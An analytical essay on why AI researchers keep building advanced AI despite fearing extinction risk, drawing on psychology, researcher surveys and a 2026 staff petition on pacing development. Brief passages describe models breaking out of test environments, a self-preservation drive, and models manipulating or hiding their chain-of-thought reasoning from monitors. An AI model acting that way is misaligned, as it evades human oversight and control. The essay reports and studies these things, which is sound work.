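The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in the 1950s that people feel discomfort, which he called cognitive dissonance, when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their actions. They try to get rid of it by changing whatever is easiest to change. An engineer with a mortgage and a good job may find it easier to revise an opinion about superintelligence than to resign.

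The simplest prediction is that people report lower risk the longer they work on capabilities. Marks has the impression that more senior staff worry more, which suggests the opposite. But seniority is not the same as time in the job, and many senior people at Anthropic joined because they were already worried.

Averages can also mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose a company hires 100 people, half of whom put the risk at 20% and half at 2%, for an average of 11%. If half the worried group leaves within three years and everyone else stays, the average falls to 8% although nobody has changed their mind. To find dissonance, somebody would have to ask the same people the same question over several years, including those who leave.

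Another difficulty for the theory is that people can reduce dissonance without changing their estimate of the risk. They can add a justification, for example by growing more confident that their employer is the most careful one. At Anthropic this may be easier than lowering the estimate, because colleagues openly quote alarming odds and a newcomer who called the danger trivial would stand out. People can also become less troubled by a bad outcome. Musk, who once called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had "somewhat reconciled" himself to building it. Even if it turned out badly, he said, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen."

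The laboratory evidence for dissonance theory is weaker than the theory's fame suggests. In a classic type of experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion, and some are made to feel that they chose to write it while others are made to feel that they had no choice. The theory predicts that those who felt free will shift further towards the position they argued for, because they cannot blame anyone else for the essay. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment in many laboratories and found no such difference, although people who argued against their own view did shift towards the opposing position compared with people who wrote about something neutral. So doing a job might well change what a person thinks of it, perhaps just through rehearsing the arguments in its favor,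 without the inner conflict Festinger proposed.

Motivated reasoning is closely related to dissonance, but it doesn't require people to have done anything they need to justify. People examine unwelcome evidence more critically than welcome evidence, and so end up believing what suits them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of the arguments people make about AI risk, includes the charge that researchers deny the risks because they find them unsettling. It also includes the opposing charge that prominent men in science warn about AI because something smarter than they are would threaten their status. Such explanations are easy to come up with, and neither helps establish whether the danger is real.

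A fair test of motivated reasoning would give AI engineers two studies with the same methods and opposite conclusions about risk, then check whether they found more flaws in the alarming one. If motivated reasoning is at work, people's estimates of the risk should also rise when they leave the industry, even if they have learned nothing new. Coxon's tone hardened after he resigned, but that may be because he felt freer to speak.

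Differences between professions can't establish whether people's work shapes their beliefs about AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI safety researchers mostly disagreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks from AI, averaging 1.57 on a 1-to-5 agreement scale, while academics and engineers both averaged above 3. Engineers may have talked themselves out of worrying, or worried people may have become safety researchers instead of engineers.

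### Knowing better and doing it anyway

Philosophers since Plato have argued about weakness of will, in which people judge that one course of action is best, all things considered, and freely take another. A familiar example is the smoker who lights a cigarette while saying "I really must quit." A researcher in this position would still believe that the systems are dangerous and that they should stop building them. Sheeran and Webb describe a milder form, in which people who want to do one thing and feel they should do another find an excuse to do what they want.

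If weakness of will kept many researchers in place, we would expect some of them to say that they ought to leave, to set deadlines for leaving and let them pass, perhaps when the next model ships or the next block of shares vests, and to be glad if someone else made the decision for them. Wanting an industry-wide slowdown would not be clear evidence of weak will, because an engineer who thinks it pointless to stop alone could reasonably want the same thing. It would be more revealing to ask engineers whether they would welcome being forced to stop *even if every competitor carried on*, because anyone who said yes would be admitting that they should already have left.

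Hardly anyone at a frontier company has publicly admitted to believing they should stop and carrying on anyway. Hinton's remark to Bostrom comes close, because he dismissed the usual arguments and admitted he was tempted, but he didn't say he ought to stop. Coxon regretted his years in pretraining, but he trusted governments to step in, which looks more like a mistaken belief than a failure to act on a correct one.

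### Believing in a danger without feeling it

The philosopher Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2007) begins with the Grand Canyon Skywalk, a glass walkway that extends 70 feet out from the rim, thousands of feet above the canyon floor. Visitors who step onto it believe it will hold, or they would stay off. But some cling to the side in terror. Gendler describes the content of their alief as "Really high up, long long way down. Not a safe place to be!"

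An alief typically combines a representation of something, a feeling and a readiness to act, which tend to trigger one another. It depends on how things look and what they bring to mind, and evidence does little to change it. In one experiment Gendler describes, people watched sugar go into two bottles and labeled one "sugar" and the other "sodium cyanide" themselves. They were then reluctant to eat from the second bottle. They had no doubt that it held sugar, and they had not forgotten this or deceived themselves, but they still responded to the label.

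The Skywalk visitor feels in danger despite believing the floor is safe. An AI engineer might have the opposite reaction, believing there is a danger but feeling safe, because the office and code are familiar, the colleagues are friendly, and nothing about a training run looks or sounds like a threat. Coxon meant something close to this when he said that it takes time to absorb emotionally that everything might go wrong.

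If this view is right, vivid experience should change what engineers do when argument has not. Gendler suggests that alief may help explain why examples affect people in ways that abstract descriptions do not. Coxon seems to have been trying to produce this effect in his resignation thread, where Nolan reports that he urged researchers to consider what the next few years "will actually feel like". Nolan also writes that the summer's hacking incidents spooked many researchers inside the companies. Someone who already put the risk of catastrophe at 10% had little reason to be surprised that a model broke out of a test environment, so a strong reaction might mean that the danger had begun to feel real. But the incidents were also evidence, and a researcher could reasonably have revised their estimate of the risk because of them.

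Other philosophers doubt that alief is needed here. In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) argues that ordinary beliefs and desires can explain many of Gendler's cases. They could also explain the engineer, who may believe that the danger is several years away and want to finish an interesting project first. Albahari (2014) accepts that aliefs exist but thinks they explain less than Gendler claims, so each case needs its own explanation.

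Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, goes further and questions whether such a person has the belief at all. He distinguishes a judgment, which someone sincerely makes at a particular moment, from a belief, which is a general tendency to think, feel and act as if something were true. He calls a person who makes the judgment but lacks much of the tendency "in-between", meaning that it is not quite right to say either that they believe it or that they don't. If many engineers are in-between about the risk of extinction, it is less puzzling that they keep building, because they only partly believe in the risk.

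### An explanation that is hard to refute

Schwitzgebel's account also shows the main weakness of these explanations. If acting on a belief is part of having it, then whether people leave or stay at a frontier company settles whether they believed in the danger, whatever they say. Yudkowsky and Soares come close to this when they write that the people who genuinely understood the threat "simply didn't start AI companies", which would mean that nothing a founder said or felt could count as understanding.

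They also distrust the reasons people give when asked. They say that when parents ask AI researchers why they are doing this, the researchers quickly reply that China would otherwise do it first. They object that nobody said so when OpenAI began. The objection is only half right, because Altman gave the same kind of reason in 2015, but about Google instead of China.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has asked frontier researchers such questions in long off-the-record interviews. According to *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, many sincerely believe that cures for all diseases and great abundance would justify the upheaval. Yet when she asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old, almost all had no idea. This could mean that they had never connected their forecasts with anyone's life, but it could equally be an honest answer to a hard question.

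A simpler possibility is that many staff don't believe the warnings. A commenter under the LessWrong post *irresponsible companies can be made of responsible employees* called it insane, though not surprising, that most people at the companies don't take their leaders' talk of extinction seriously. Another replied that this was pretty normal, since leaders find it very hard to make employees believe specific things. If so, Coxon often mistook disagreement at OpenAI for a failure to absorb the stakes.

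This view is useful only if evidence could show it to be wrong, and people's private lives are one source of such evidence. Someone who sees a 50% chance that everyone will be dead in ten years has a good reason to save less for old age. If engineers with estimates like that do save less, the belief affects their conduct, and something else must explain why they stay in their jobs. The test doesn't work for people with low estimates. Someone whose estimate is 10% is still about 90% as likely to need retirement savings as someone who expects no catastrophe, so saving a normal amount doesn't show whether they act on the belief.

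A company could also test this view by offering its capabilities researchers guaranteed safety jobs at the same pay, with a deadline for deciding. If inertia or the lack of a clear next step holds worried researchers back, many of them should accept. If they decline and can explain why, they probably have reasons for staying that this view overlooks.

Some people are evidence against this view. Hubinger looks for ways alignment could fail, and Carlsmith explained at length why he moved to Anthropic. Either may be making a terrible mistake, but it would be hard to argue that they have not thought about what they believe. The view is more plausible for engineers who have never had to explain to anyone why they stay.

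## Do AI researchers believe superintelligence cannot be controlled?

Every explanation so far is based on the assumption that many AI researchers fear losing control of superintelligence. Hubinger, Marks and Coxon do, but three people who have all worked at one company are not a good sample of the field. Broader surveys suggest that researchers typically put the chance of AI causing human extinction or something as bad at 5% or 10%, and that very few name this as their main worry about AI.

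None of the large surveys included a direct question about whether people could control a superintelligence, so nobody knows how many researchers share Yampolskiy's view that control is impossible.

### The best-known probabilities

The most quoted figures come from a survey that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They emailed people who had published the year before at six leading venues for AI research, and offered $50 for about 16 minutes' work. They got 2,778 replies from 18,459 working addresses, a response rate of 15%. The journal version came out in October 2025, two years after the survey.

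Participants had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would one day exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each also answered one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

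| What people gave a probability for | Answers | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| An "extremely bad" outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 38% |
| "Future AI advances" causing extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% |
| The same, but "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 41% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 51% |

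The median was 5% for an extremely bad outcome and 5% or 10% for the other questions.

The share of respondents who put the chance of extinction at 10% or above was four points higher when the question specified inability to control AI than when it asked about AI in general. This is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Terrorists might use AI to design a virus, for example. Different people answered the two questions, and with samples of this size a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so it may mean nothing. If the gap is real, naming a cause may have made the disaster easier to imagine. Either way, researchers who think about extinction from AI seem to have mostly loss of control in mind.

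But we can't tell from an answer of 10% whether someone thinks people could control a superintelligence, because the answer also depends on how likely they think anyone is to build one and how badly they expect a loss of control to end. Suppose one researcher is certain that nobody could control a superintelligence, but sees only a 20% chance that anyone builds one and a 50% chance that losing control would end so badly. That researcher would answer 10%. Another is certain that someone will build one and that losing control would be fatal, but thinks people have a 90% chance of keeping control. This researcher would also answer 10%, although the two disagree almost completely about control.

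Respondents also answered a question closer to the difficulty of alignment, about a warning by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, that with advanced AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of these, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems, possibly because they thought they had time. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047.

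### What they wanted others to do

In Grace and colleagues' survey, 70% of respondents said society should prioritize AI safety research more than it does now, up from 49% in 2016. The survey defined such research broadly, as any AI-related work aimed mainly at minimizing risks, so someone who worried only about unreliable software could agree. Respondents could also want society to prioritize safety research more without wanting to do any themselves.

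Respondents to the 2023 survey also chose which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally. Of those who answered, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 39% faster progress. Under that assumption, slowing down wouldn't let someone less careful pull ahead, so researchers who carry on only because of the race should have chosen slower progress. Only 35% did, so the race can't have been the main reason most of these people kept working in 2023, though staff at frontier companies may have felt differently.

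Cognitive dissonance would predict that researchers' estimates of risk fall with time in the field, and the survey also allows a rough check of this. Among all respondents, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. That share was 54% among those with five or more years in their current field, 51% for ten or more, and 48% for twenty or more. The drop is small, and people who entered AI twenty years ago differ from newcomers in many other ways.

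More than half of respondents (55%) also said that concerns about future risks from AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Many of them were presumably thinking of killer robots, or of newspaper stories about them, rather than their own estimates.

### An aging survey

These answers predate the hacking incidents of summer 2026 and Hubinger's warning about recursive self-improvement. Opinion can also change quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, but the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48% to 38%.

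Grace has since run the survey again, and in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods she lists a 2024 round with "results coming soon". AlexChalk (2025) asked for newer data in a forum post, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, and Grace replied in July 2025 that the results "should be out soon". AI Impacts does not appear to have published them yet.

### Objections to the survey

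Several researchers objected to the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, says he read the questions and declined to answer. He thought many of them took a "doomer" perspective, and he objected to having to assume that someone will build machines that outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes extinction from AI very seriously.

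Dietterich's refusal illustrates a real problem, since the figures rise when skeptics decline to answer. But this kind of refusal seems to have had a limited effect. Another 492 people opened the survey and answered nothing. Even if all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%, the share putting it at 10% or higher would have fallen from 38% to about 32%. Nobody can do the same calculation for the much larger number who never opened the survey. Still, the respondents don't appear to have been enthusiasts, since the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and just 10% of them said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

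His complaint about the assumption is fair but makes little difference, because the questions that did not require people to assume high-level machine intelligence produced higher shares.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, correctly suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, but their answers were similar to everyone else's. People who worked in industry were also underrepresented, with a share of respondents only 61% as large as their share of non-respondents. That gap is more serious for the question of why people build superintelligence.

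Van Erven's objection is the hardest to answer, because most respondents had probably never worked out a probability of extinction before. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of the danger from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower after they saw the odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be harder to sway, but some may still have written 5% or 10% to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out".

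Grace replied that there should be at least one survey on whether researchers think extinction is a real concern. That is reasonable, and the survey shows that the concern extends well beyond a few famous researchers, but it is much weaker evidence for any exact number.

### Asking about worries instead

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026) that it is wrong to ask scientists for probabilities, because this treats them as if they could see the future and hides how uncertain they are. They also object that an organization focused on existential risk ran the AI Impacts survey.

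In June and July 2024 they ran their own survey, inviting 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and offering no payment. About 7.6% started it, 5.3% finished, and 4,260 responses were usable. Over three-quarters of these respondents worked at universities or research organizations. The main question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people answered it. The team sorted the answers by hand.

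Only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%).

The 3.4% leaves out some people who were worried about control. The team counted "alignment and control" separately, at 4.0%. Smaller categories covered advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and people's loss of agency (1.0%). Together the five come to at most 12%, because one answer could fall into as many as three categories, so even the most generous count leaves nearly nine in ten researchers worrying most about something else. The team member who did most of the sorting acknowledges in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that "subjective judgment" shaped the categories.

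These answers are compatible with the AI Impacts survey, though they seem to contradict it. If every researcher gave extinction a 10% chance but worried more about fake videos, because those were already doing harm, all of them would answer "at least 10%" to Grace's question and none would name extinction in the London survey. Grace and colleagues found a similar order of concerns when they listed eleven possible harms. They reported that 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI whose makers had set its goals wrongly ranked seventh by the share who thought it deserved extreme concern.

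O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal" technology and not as a potential superintelligence. Among their respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. The survey didn't define AGI, which people generally use to mean AI that matches human ability across most tasks. Of those who thought AGI inevitable, 5% named extinction or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Those who worried and those who wanted speed may be different people, but belief in very powerful AI clearly doesn't push everyone towards caution.

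AI's benefits may explain some of this. Among respondents, 87% thought the benefits matched or outweighed the risks, and only 9% thought the risks were greater. O'Donovan and colleagues also describe an earlier survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which 41% saw both high risks and high benefits. People with that view have a reason to keep working on AI even if they fear it.

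### Do skeptics know the arguments?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field examined whether researchers who dismiss the danger have encountered the arguments for it. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and received 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about 18 worked in industry, and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program. He asked how well they knew four ideas from safety research.

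| Idea | What it means | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of capable agents to seek the same subgoals, such as survival, whatever their final goal | 21% |
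| Coherent extrapolated volition | The proposal that AI should pursue what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% |

Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Yet the concept is central to the argument that a superintelligence would resist being switched off, since a system can achieve little once it is shut down.

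Field also found that 35% of respondents agreed that "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed, compared with 41% of the rest. The least concerned respondents were generally the least familiar with safety research, and Field suggests that some skepticism about the risks comes from not knowing the arguments.

His evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so familiarity explained only about 5% of the variation in answers. Only about 25 people knew scalable oversight well, and they probably included most of the safety researchers, who had chosen their careers because they were worried. Worry may be at least as much a cause of reading about safety as a result of it.

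Field ran a small experiment that could have shown which was the cause and which the effect. He gave each participant one of four passages to read, including Russell's explanation of the alignment problem and a magazine article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever passage people read. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the result doesn't support the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they heard the argument.

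Field thinks the disagreement about control comes from a more basic one about what an AI system is. The answers fell into two clusters, which he calls AI as a "controllable tool" and AI as an "uncontrollable agent". People who thought future AI would have no goals of its own also tended to think that they could switch it off and that others exaggerate the danger. People who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to take catastrophe seriously. On this account, engineers who spend their days fixing software have good reason to see AI as a tool.

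The survey also shows that researchers can express general concern about catastrophic risks and still think people overstate them. In the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about these risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

### Researchers who study self-improvement

The most recent evidence from people inside frontier companies comes from interviews in August and September 2025. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 people and spoke to 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about AI systems that do AI research. Krueger is the David Krueger who testified in Canada. Seven of those who accepted worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, and nine were academics.

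Twenty of the 25 interviewees called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people said it would make every other risk worse, and in 17 interviews they feared that development would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. That fear is closer to Hubinger's worry about time than to Yampolskiy's view. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

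The sample is small and not random. Field and colleagues found seven people by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, and eight through conference workshops, one of which was about models that improve themselves without human supervision. They found the other ten through personal contacts and recommendations. The team deliberately included critics of the idea, but some participants were probably helping to automate research they considered very dangerous to automate. The interviewers asked participants what motivated their work and how worried they were, but not how they reconciled the two.

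The interviews suggest that surveys of the whole field may not reflect views at frontier companies. Every interviewee at such a company said colleagues regularly discussed self-improvement, and some said their leaders encouraged it. Academics were more skeptical, and one participant said that raising the subject at a university could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A former company researcher thought insiders worried more because they had seen earlier objections to rapid progress prove false. Others pointed out that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have investors to impress.

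Grace and colleagues, by contrast, found the same median estimate of extinction risk, 5%, in academia and industry. But their survey counted any company as "industry", and most companies that employ AI researchers are not trying to build superintelligence.

### The people most worried

People who lead work on AI safety give estimates several times higher. Before a summit on existential risk in February 2026, attendees estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%, with answers from 5% to 95%. One of them could not see how humans would keep control of something far more intelligent than themselves.

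People who attend a summit on existential risk usually already believe the risk is large. One critic in the same community complained that the organizers had invited people with similar views and had suggested they read essays promoting those views. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered the questions before reading any of the essays.

The 25% also depends on what respondents meant by "disempowerment". One respondent put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that people would permanently lose power, which might not make the future bad. Another would not count humanity deliberately handing over power to successors that shared many of its values. The group leaned very slightly towards the community putting fewer resources into preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Nearly all of that leaning came from those who expected AGI later, and some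 may have thought other dangers were more neglected.

Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, are at the other extreme. Grace and colleagues report that 88 of them in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. AI experts in the same tournament gave 3%. Extinction is a narrower outcome than disempowerment, and AI has changed a lot since 2022, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.38% and 25%, so much of it must come from who was answering.

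### The questions surveys leave out

All these researchers made forecasts, described their worries or said what society should do, but hardly anyone asked them whether their own work adds to the danger, or what they would do if it did. This seriously limits the use of their answers in explaining why they carry on, because a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may work on medical images, and one who works on pretraining may give it no chance.

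Many researchers would probably deny that their work brings superintelligence nearer. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing machine-learning methods could produce AGI. In a survey of 475 members of Dietterich's former association, described by O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce it. Someone who thinks language models won't lead to superintelligence can work on improving them and still fear superintelligence without contradiction. Progress since these surveys may have changed some minds.

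In a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects. Yet nearly a quarter of the worries respondents wrote down were about how other people would use AI. The team saw some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses, which resembles the moral disengagement Bandura described.

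Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about refusing work in a 2019 survey, published in 2021. Respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to other military uses of AI. So AI researchers are willing to say that their profession should not build certain things. However, an engineer who objects to a weapons contract can often move to another project at the same company, while someone at a frontier company who objects to superintelligence may have no other project to move to.

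In March 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts and asked them to respond to the standard arguments for extinction risk. Field later took the nine statements in his survey from 42 of those interviews, including the objections that AGI is too far away to worry about, that people can always turn an AI off, and that safety work slows important progress. These are reasons for not being afraid, given before ChatGPT was released, and they explain little about researchers who are afraid and stay in the field.

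*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, claims that virtually all experts who think superintelligence is feasible soon also think nobody could control it if someone built it before solving alignment. According to the paper, these experts include many chief executives and researchers at leading AI companies, who differ from the pessimists mainly in expecting a solution in time. The authors, who work at the campaign group ControlAI and the AI company Conjecture, relied on published statements, not a poll, and the claim remains untested. It would be particularly useful to put it to staff at frontier AI companies in a survey. A single question could check it, and another could ask how likely they think a solution is before their own employer needs one.

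## Would staff at AI companies slow down if others did?

Surveys have rarely asked staff at frontier companies what they would do if their rivals slowed down. The nearest substitute is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July petition signed by Hubinger, Marks and more than a thousand others. They warned that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They also said that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

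People who would slow down if they trusted others to do the same (an assurance game) could sign this statement, but so could people who would race anyway (a prisoner's dilemma). Telling them apart requires looking at the reasons signers gave and at what their companies did.

### What the signers did not ask for

The signers did not ask any company to slow down now. They did not set a threshold for starting a slowdown or say who would decide. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told Nolan that the many signers he had talked to don't want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

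Some of the petition's signers don't want AI to progress more slowly than it does today. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, signed it. Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, quotes him in *The Pacing of the Frontier* as saying that he and most signers he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 miles an hour to 10,000. A researcher with this view could consistently support the petition while working on the next model at full speed.

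Other signers are far more alarmed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic guessed there was a 40% chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. Geoff Penington of OpenAI said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now kind of wishes it were harder.

### Who signed, and how many

Amodei and four other Anthropic co-founders signed the petition. So did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI officially endorsed it. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

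akrolsmir (2026), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved the list on the first day under the title *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures, of which 533 came from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Barak and Carlsmith were on it, and so was Coxon, who was still at Anthropic. At least seven signers gave pretraining as part of their job title and at least five gave reinforcement learning, so the petition drew in people who do capabilities work as well as safety researchers.

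The number of signatories reached 1,224 the next day and 1,273 the day after that, according to Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to "deliberately pace" development* (2026). By August 2 it was 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison's blog. About six in seven of those people had signed on the first day. Growth slowed after more than a thousand names were public, perhaps because the organizers had already approached most of the people likely to sign. If many staff had been keeping quiet until they knew that colleagues agreed with them, signing might have sped up at that point.

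AI researcher Andrew Trask estimated what share of each company's staff had signed the open letter by that first evening. Mowshowitz gives Trask's figures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

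The staff numbers are uncertain. LinkedIn counts people who list a company as their employer, which can include contractors and people who have left. OpenAI had about 4,000 employees in the 2025 figures on stock pay. If it still had that many, nearly 9% of its staff would have signed, close to Anthropic's share. OpenAI has presumably grown since then, so the true share is probably between that and the LinkedIn-based figure. Google's total of 10,219 is far too low for the whole company and must be roughly DeepMind's, but the signers include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. DeepMind's own share is therefore probably below 1.9%.

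People who didn't sign don't necessarily oppose the petition. Some had probably not heard of it by the first evening, and the totals include sales staff and recruiters. Still, around nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed a mild request that their chief executive supported. His support made signing low-risk, so a signature there is weak evidence of what a person would give up for a slowdown. But across all the companies, 267 of the first-day signers withheld their names.

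### The reasons they gave

Seventy of the first-day signers left a public comment. The table below shows how many comments included each reason. Some comments are counted in more than one row, and another reader would probably sort a few differently.

| Reason | Comments |
|---|---|
| Companies are racing one another | 11 |
| Countries are racing one another | 7 |
| There is a race, without saying whose | 6 |
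| The means to slow down should exist before anyone needs them | 18 |
| Doubts about slowing down, or about the tools for it | 10 |
| None of these | 37 |

Altogether, 20 commenters mentioned a race. About half of the 37 in the last row called for cooperation or regulation without mentioning a race, and most of the rest wrote about the speed of progress or its dangers.

Only three commenters named China, fewer than the public debate would suggest, and two of them saw it as a possible partner. The third, Alex Zhao of OpenAI, thought American companies could coordinate fairly easily and that an arms race with China was the much larger threat. Six of the seven people who mentioned a race between countries worked at OpenAI. None worked at Anthropic, although its CEO, Dario Amodei, often warns about authoritarian governments getting ahead.

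Jeff Klingner, a software engineer at Google, came closest to describing an assurance game. He wrote that coordination becomes possible once people in both countries and at all the companies see that everyone else also thinks they need to slow down. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, is the kind of capabilities researcher this question is about. He said he was "quite afraid" of every path he could see that did not include a negotiated slowdown in the near future.

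Nobody rejected slowing down in all circumstances, as one would expect from people who had just signed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wrote that slowing down meant the industry should put more of its effort into safety, not do less research and development.

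Only Swante Scholz of Google said his own company was making a catastrophe more likely. None of the 70 said what they would personally do if rivals did or didn't slow down.

These 70 people chose to sign and then to comment, so they can't be taken to represent AI company staff, or even the other signers. Meta's employees made up 5% of the signers but wrote 20% of the comments. All but five commenters gave their names, and people may prefer to blame the race rather than their company when their employer can read what they write. One of the anonymous five, from Anthropic, wrote that the debate inside the companies is about whether AI will advance itself beyond control "in two years or four".

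### Too gentle for some

Soares thinks the signers understated the danger. In comments that thezvi reproduces, he goes through the petition clause by clause, starting with the opening remark that a better future is "not guaranteed". He says experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilization is 2% to 20% or more than 90%, and that officials would immediately close a bridge whose engineers disagreed that way.

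He also objects to the phrase "emerging risks". He says readers will think of models that break out of test environments, while many signers mean machines that displace humanity. He would have preferred the signers to say that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. But he praises their openness about the prospect of automated AI research and is glad they made the statement.

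Mowshowitz agrees with much of this but defends the wording, because many people would not have signed a petition that said "stop." He is probably right, but that makes the petition weaker evidence. The organizers got both Ball and Thomas to sign by leaving out the questions they disagree on, including how much of a slowdown would be enough.

### OpenAI's chief scientist on why he continues

Jakub Pachocki, who signed as OpenAI's chief scientist, explained his position much more fully on September 6 in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). He writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards, and he wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

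Pachocki says one reason is that OpenAI can rely less and less on its main way of checking whether alignment holds up in new situations, which is to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company rewards a model for its results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. But models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which the company does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing out their reasoning at all.

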